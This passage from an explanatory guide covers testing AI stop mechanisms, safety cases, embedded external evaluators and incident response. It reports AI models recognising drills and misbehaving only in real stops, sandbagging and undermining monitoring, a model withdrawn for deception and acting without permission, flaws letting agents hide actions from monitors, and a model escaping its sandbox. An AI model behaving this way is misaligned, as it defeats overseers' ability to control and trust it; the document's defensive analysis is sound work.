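The bound also assumes that a drill resembles a real stop, but an agent might notice the difference. Suppose an agent recognises nine drills in ten and never defeats those, but defeats 5 per cent of the stops it believes are real. It would then defeat only 0.5 per cent of drills and have a 22 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. Its failure rate in real stops would be five times the bound.

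OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In a sketch of future safety arguments, Anthropic imagines developers who can't rule out that their model deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities or undermines monitoring. However many drills such a model passed, they would not establish how it behaves outside them.

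A gateway can't recognise a drill unless somebody has programmed it to, so the bound works fairly well for the gateway's ordinary faults. It is much weaker evidence about what agents will do, because an agent might behave well only in drills. The company should therefore also record the outcome of every real stop. At ten real stops a day, it would have 300 outcomes in a month.

#### Agents that have changed since the test

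A clean record applies only to the system that was tested, and a newer model may behave worse. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In tests, it had been more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

When the invented company changes its model, it should restart the count for every test that depends on the agent's behaviour. Drills of the gateway's ordinary operation still count if nobody has changed the gateway. But a more capable agent may find a flaw that earlier agents missed, so the security testers should attack the gateway again with the new model.

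### From test results to a safety case

A safety case sets out every claim that the decision to rely on the tool depends on, with the evidence for each. A clean record of drills supports only one of those claims, about one part of the tool. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits a safety case to a given context, so a case for agents that draft letters does not cover the same agents when they pay invoices.

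OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

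1. The training team writes the case. It has to cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the sandbox and the infrastructure around it contain the model, and how monitors detect trouble. Among the required evidence are continuous attacks by testers and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
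3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

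The dissent is a good idea that takes little effort. However, one of the monitoring rules has a gap. The rule automatically pauses training if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In the September escape, a reviewer acknowledged the alert after about three minutes, according to CIOL, so this rule would not have stopped the run. The invented company should tie the automatic pause to a decision about the alert, since an acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen it.

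#### Developers who judge their own case

The people who write the case, dissent from it and approve it all work for a company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI holds the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they still share colleagues, deadlines and often financial interests with the team they are judging. Operators in other industries also write their own safety cases, because they know their plants best, but the operator of a British nuclear plant has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission.

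Mowshowitz wants more people to hold a veto, including board members and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it, which would give developers earlier warning, much as aviation learns from near misses. He thinks the full list would be a large improvement but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. OpenAI would probably agree about the current state of the art, given what it concedes about rigour.

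The guidelines also leave out most of what an ordinary company needs. According to The Indian Express, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside OpenAI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise covers developers of frontier models but not companies that build products on them. The invented company can ask its provider for a safety case, but it has to write its own for the work it gives its agents.

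### What outsiders have been able to check

An outside check has already found faults in a working oversight tool. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get past security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

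OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. The exercise shows that two outsiders with good access can find serious faults in three weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that the system now works, because nobody outside the company has repeated the tests.

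#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer is still training the model or using it internally. These tests also reveal little about the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everything. Apollo offers embedded evaluations, so it stands to gain from this argument, but the argument is sound for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

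By December 2026, two developers had arrangements of this kind:

- **Anthropic** announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't block their publications. It can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees.
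- **OpenAI** signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

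Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI instead gives each evaluator the access a particular assessment needs. That may be enough to test a claim OpenAI has chosen, but an evaluator with wider access can also find a problem nobody thought to ask about.

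Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. This format would fit safety cases well. Apollo warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have no influence on decisions.

All of this relies on agreements the developers signed voluntarily. Perez proposes giving public authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop would depend on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. State governments have also taken up outside auditing, through audits under Illinois's SB 315 and a registry of auditors in California. Before relying on either state measure, a company should check that it is in force, that it covers the company's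 provider, and that the auditors test the stop itself as well as reading the provider's documents.

The invented company can pay a security firm for two weeks of testing, though it can't embed METR in its offices. The contract should give the testers access to the live settings, let them report to the board without the engineering manager's approval, and include a return visit to test the repairs.

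### After a failed test or a real incident

A failed test calls for the same steps as a real incident, though staff can move faster when nobody has suffered harm.

1. **Halt.** Overseers stop the agent and any others that could do the same thing. If the oversight tool itself failed, they halt every agent that depends on the failed part.
2. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the logs, the tool's settings and the agent's working files to storage that nobody can overwrite. They do this before any repair.
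3. **Find the cause.** OpenAI's guidelines recommend experiments that remove one element of the training at a time, or that sample a model's behaviour repeatedly. A company that rents its model can rebuild the job and change one condition per run. If the agent misbehaves in only one run out of five, ten runs still have an 11 per cent chance of showing nothing, so a few quiet runs don't clear it.
4. **Repair.** The repair should cover the human part of the failure too. If an alert reached someone who didn't know whether she could stop the run, a software patch alone won't help.
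5. **Retest.** Somebody other than the repairer repeats the failed test, then the other tests, because a repair can break something that used to work.
6. **Resume in stages.** The person with authority to resume lets a small part of the work restart under tight limits, and extends it as evidence accumulates.

People outside the company may also need to act. A bank or a customer can often limit the damage, but only if the company tells them early. OpenAI's guidelines call for telling affected third parties as soon as possible and publishing the findings after the investigation.

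OpenAI's recoveries show what staged resumption can look like. When it cleared research jobs one by one after the Hugging Face attack, it moved safety work to the secured environments first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. For the long-running model that escaped its sandbox to post its results, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents before it restored limited access. The first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and OpenAI says it has kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. In July, several weeks after the restart, it reported no serious circumvention. That is encouraging, but the report comes from the developer and covers a short period of limited use.

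The 3/n rule helps decide how long each stage should last. Suppose the invented company restarts ten agents, which together take 10,000 actions a day. Three clean days put the rate of harmful actions below about 1 in 10,000, assuming that the monitors catch everything. The company's normal rate is 1 in 100,000, so it can detect only a large increase at this stage. With 100 agents, three more clean days would be enough to check that the rate is about normal or lower.

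### A completed assessment

Suppose the invented company has tested its tool against its first two requirements.

| | Stopping an agent | Keeping it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | All activity ends within 30 seconds | No restart or restored backup lets the agent resume |
| Test | One drill an hour for 125 days, on different servers and kinds of work | Stop the drill agent, then restore the midnight backup on a replacement server |
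| Result | 3,000 drills without a failure, the slowest taking 27 seconds | The tool loaded the old list and let the agent run |
| Way of losing control | Delay and subversion | Reset |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The pass supports the limited claim that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 ordinary stops fail. The drill agent never tried to resist, so the company does not claim that the gateway would work against an agent trying to get around it. The security firm will test that separately.

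The failure happened because an engineer had set the tool to accept any record during a move, and the replacement server's counter started at zero. An intruder who forced a move could therefore have released every agent stopped since midnight.

The company decides not to rely on the tool for irreversible work until engineers have repaired this fault. It halts the 300 agents that can move money or change customers' records. The other 700 keep running because they edit internal files that staff can restore. Nobody may move or restore the tool until the repair is finished. Engineers save the settings and logs, remove the exception, and copy the old counter value to the new server. They also make the gateway refuse any tool whose change number is lower than the last one it received.

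A colleague who did not work on the repair then runs 30 restarts with different backups and servers, and all of them pass. This shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10. The company accepts this limit because it restarts the tool only a few times a year and the gateway now runs its own check. The repair and retest take 12 hours, during which the idle agents cost €72,000.

The head of security, who has no project waiting, lets 30 of the 300 agents resume for a day with payments of at most €100. If that day passes without a problem, the rest resume too. Her approval expires after six months, or sooner if the company changes its model, its gateway or the tool's server.
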